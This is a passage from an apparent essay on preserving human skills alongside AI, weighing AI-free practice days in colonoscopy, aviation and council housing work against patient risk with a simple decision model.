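A two-week test checks whether people can still do the work, and frequent practice might preserve that ability. The council could follow the Sabbath's example and switch off its system for everyone on the first Monday of every month. It would allow an override for anyone in danger, but not to clear a backlog.

Airlines have faced a similar problem with autopilots. In 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors of an Air France jet over the Atlantic, the autopilot disconnected, and the crew mishandled the plane, which crashed, killing all 228 people on board. In January 2013, after seeing more errors in manual flying, the US Federal Aviation Administration advised airlines to encourage pilots to fly by hand in suitable conditions. This practice adds little risk for passengers, because a pilot can choose a clear day, with a colleague watching and the autopilot ready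 to take over, and can rehearse emergencies in a simulator.

Patients would bear more of the burden of switching AI off. Budzyń and colleagues cite a pooled analysis of 20 trials in which AI raised the share of colonoscopies that found an adenoma by 8.1 percentage points. At that rate, a clinic that does 1,000 colonoscopies a year and switches AI off one day in five would find adenomas in about 16 fewer patients a year. The true number may be lower, since Budzyń and colleagues suspect that in some trials doctors did badly without AI because they had got used to it. Even so, a few of those patients could develop a cancer that the clinic would otherwise have prevented.

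The model gives a rough idea of how much practice is worthwhile. Suppose that regular practice keeps *E* at 0.5 and that without it *E* falls to 0.05, with the other numbers as before. The principal then averages 90 on decisions with advice if she practises and 81 if she doesn't. When she decides alone, she averages only 50. If she makes a share *s* of her decisions alone, practice pays when

90 − 40*s* > 81

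which means that *s* must be below 22.5%. If the adviser's interests match hers more closely, with *α* at 0.95, the limit falls to about 5%. These figures leave out the effort of learning, and nobody knows how much practice it would take to keep *E* at 0.5.

The case for practice is much stronger if the adviser might fail. If the system goes down, the principal who has practised gets 50 and the one who hasn't gets 5. If *α* drops to 0.3 without anyone noticing, they get 65 and 33.5 respectively. Periods without AI are therefore best understood as insurance. They look wasteful in years when nothing goes wrong, and they sacrifice more performance as AI gets better.

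There is little evidence that regular days without AI preserve doctors' skills. The Polish centres already had such days, because a trial there switched the software on and off by date. After the software was introduced, doctors still did 47% of their examinations without it, far more than a weekly day without AI would provide, and detection fell in those examinations. The days without AI failed to prevent the fall if AI caused it, but the study is not relevant if the workload was the cause. The Norwegian doctors kept their skills through a long stretch with AI, which suggests that doctors may not need breaks over a period of that length.

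Practice probably has to include feedback, because a doctor who misses a growth on a day without AI usually never finds out. If the software checked her work afterwards, she could learn what she missed and the patient would be protected. But she may look less carefully if she knows the software will check. Budzyń and colleagues mention an experiment on breast scans in which readers detected less when they expected help from a computer.

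In *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, Sahoo (2026) argues that governments should require slow human deliberation on their most important choices, even where AI would choose better, because the ability to deliberate weakens with disuse. Sahoo supports this with a simulation, but its results depend heavily on how fast Sahoo assumes that ability declines. The proposal is easier to defend for choices about which goals to pursue, where there may be no agreed measure by which AI does better, than for technical tasks such as colonoscopies.

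If only one hospital adopted days without AI, it could lose patients to its rivals and would be open to malpractice claims. A regulator could protect hospitals by requiring the same amount of practice from all of them, though patients examined on those days would still bear the risk of worse care. Where possible, staff could practise on old cases instead. A council's housing officers, for example, might spend one day a month ruling on closed appeals without the AI system, then compare their rulings with what later reviews established. Nobody would lose a home through their mistakes, but the council would have to pay for the officers' time and keep adding recent cases as housing law changed.
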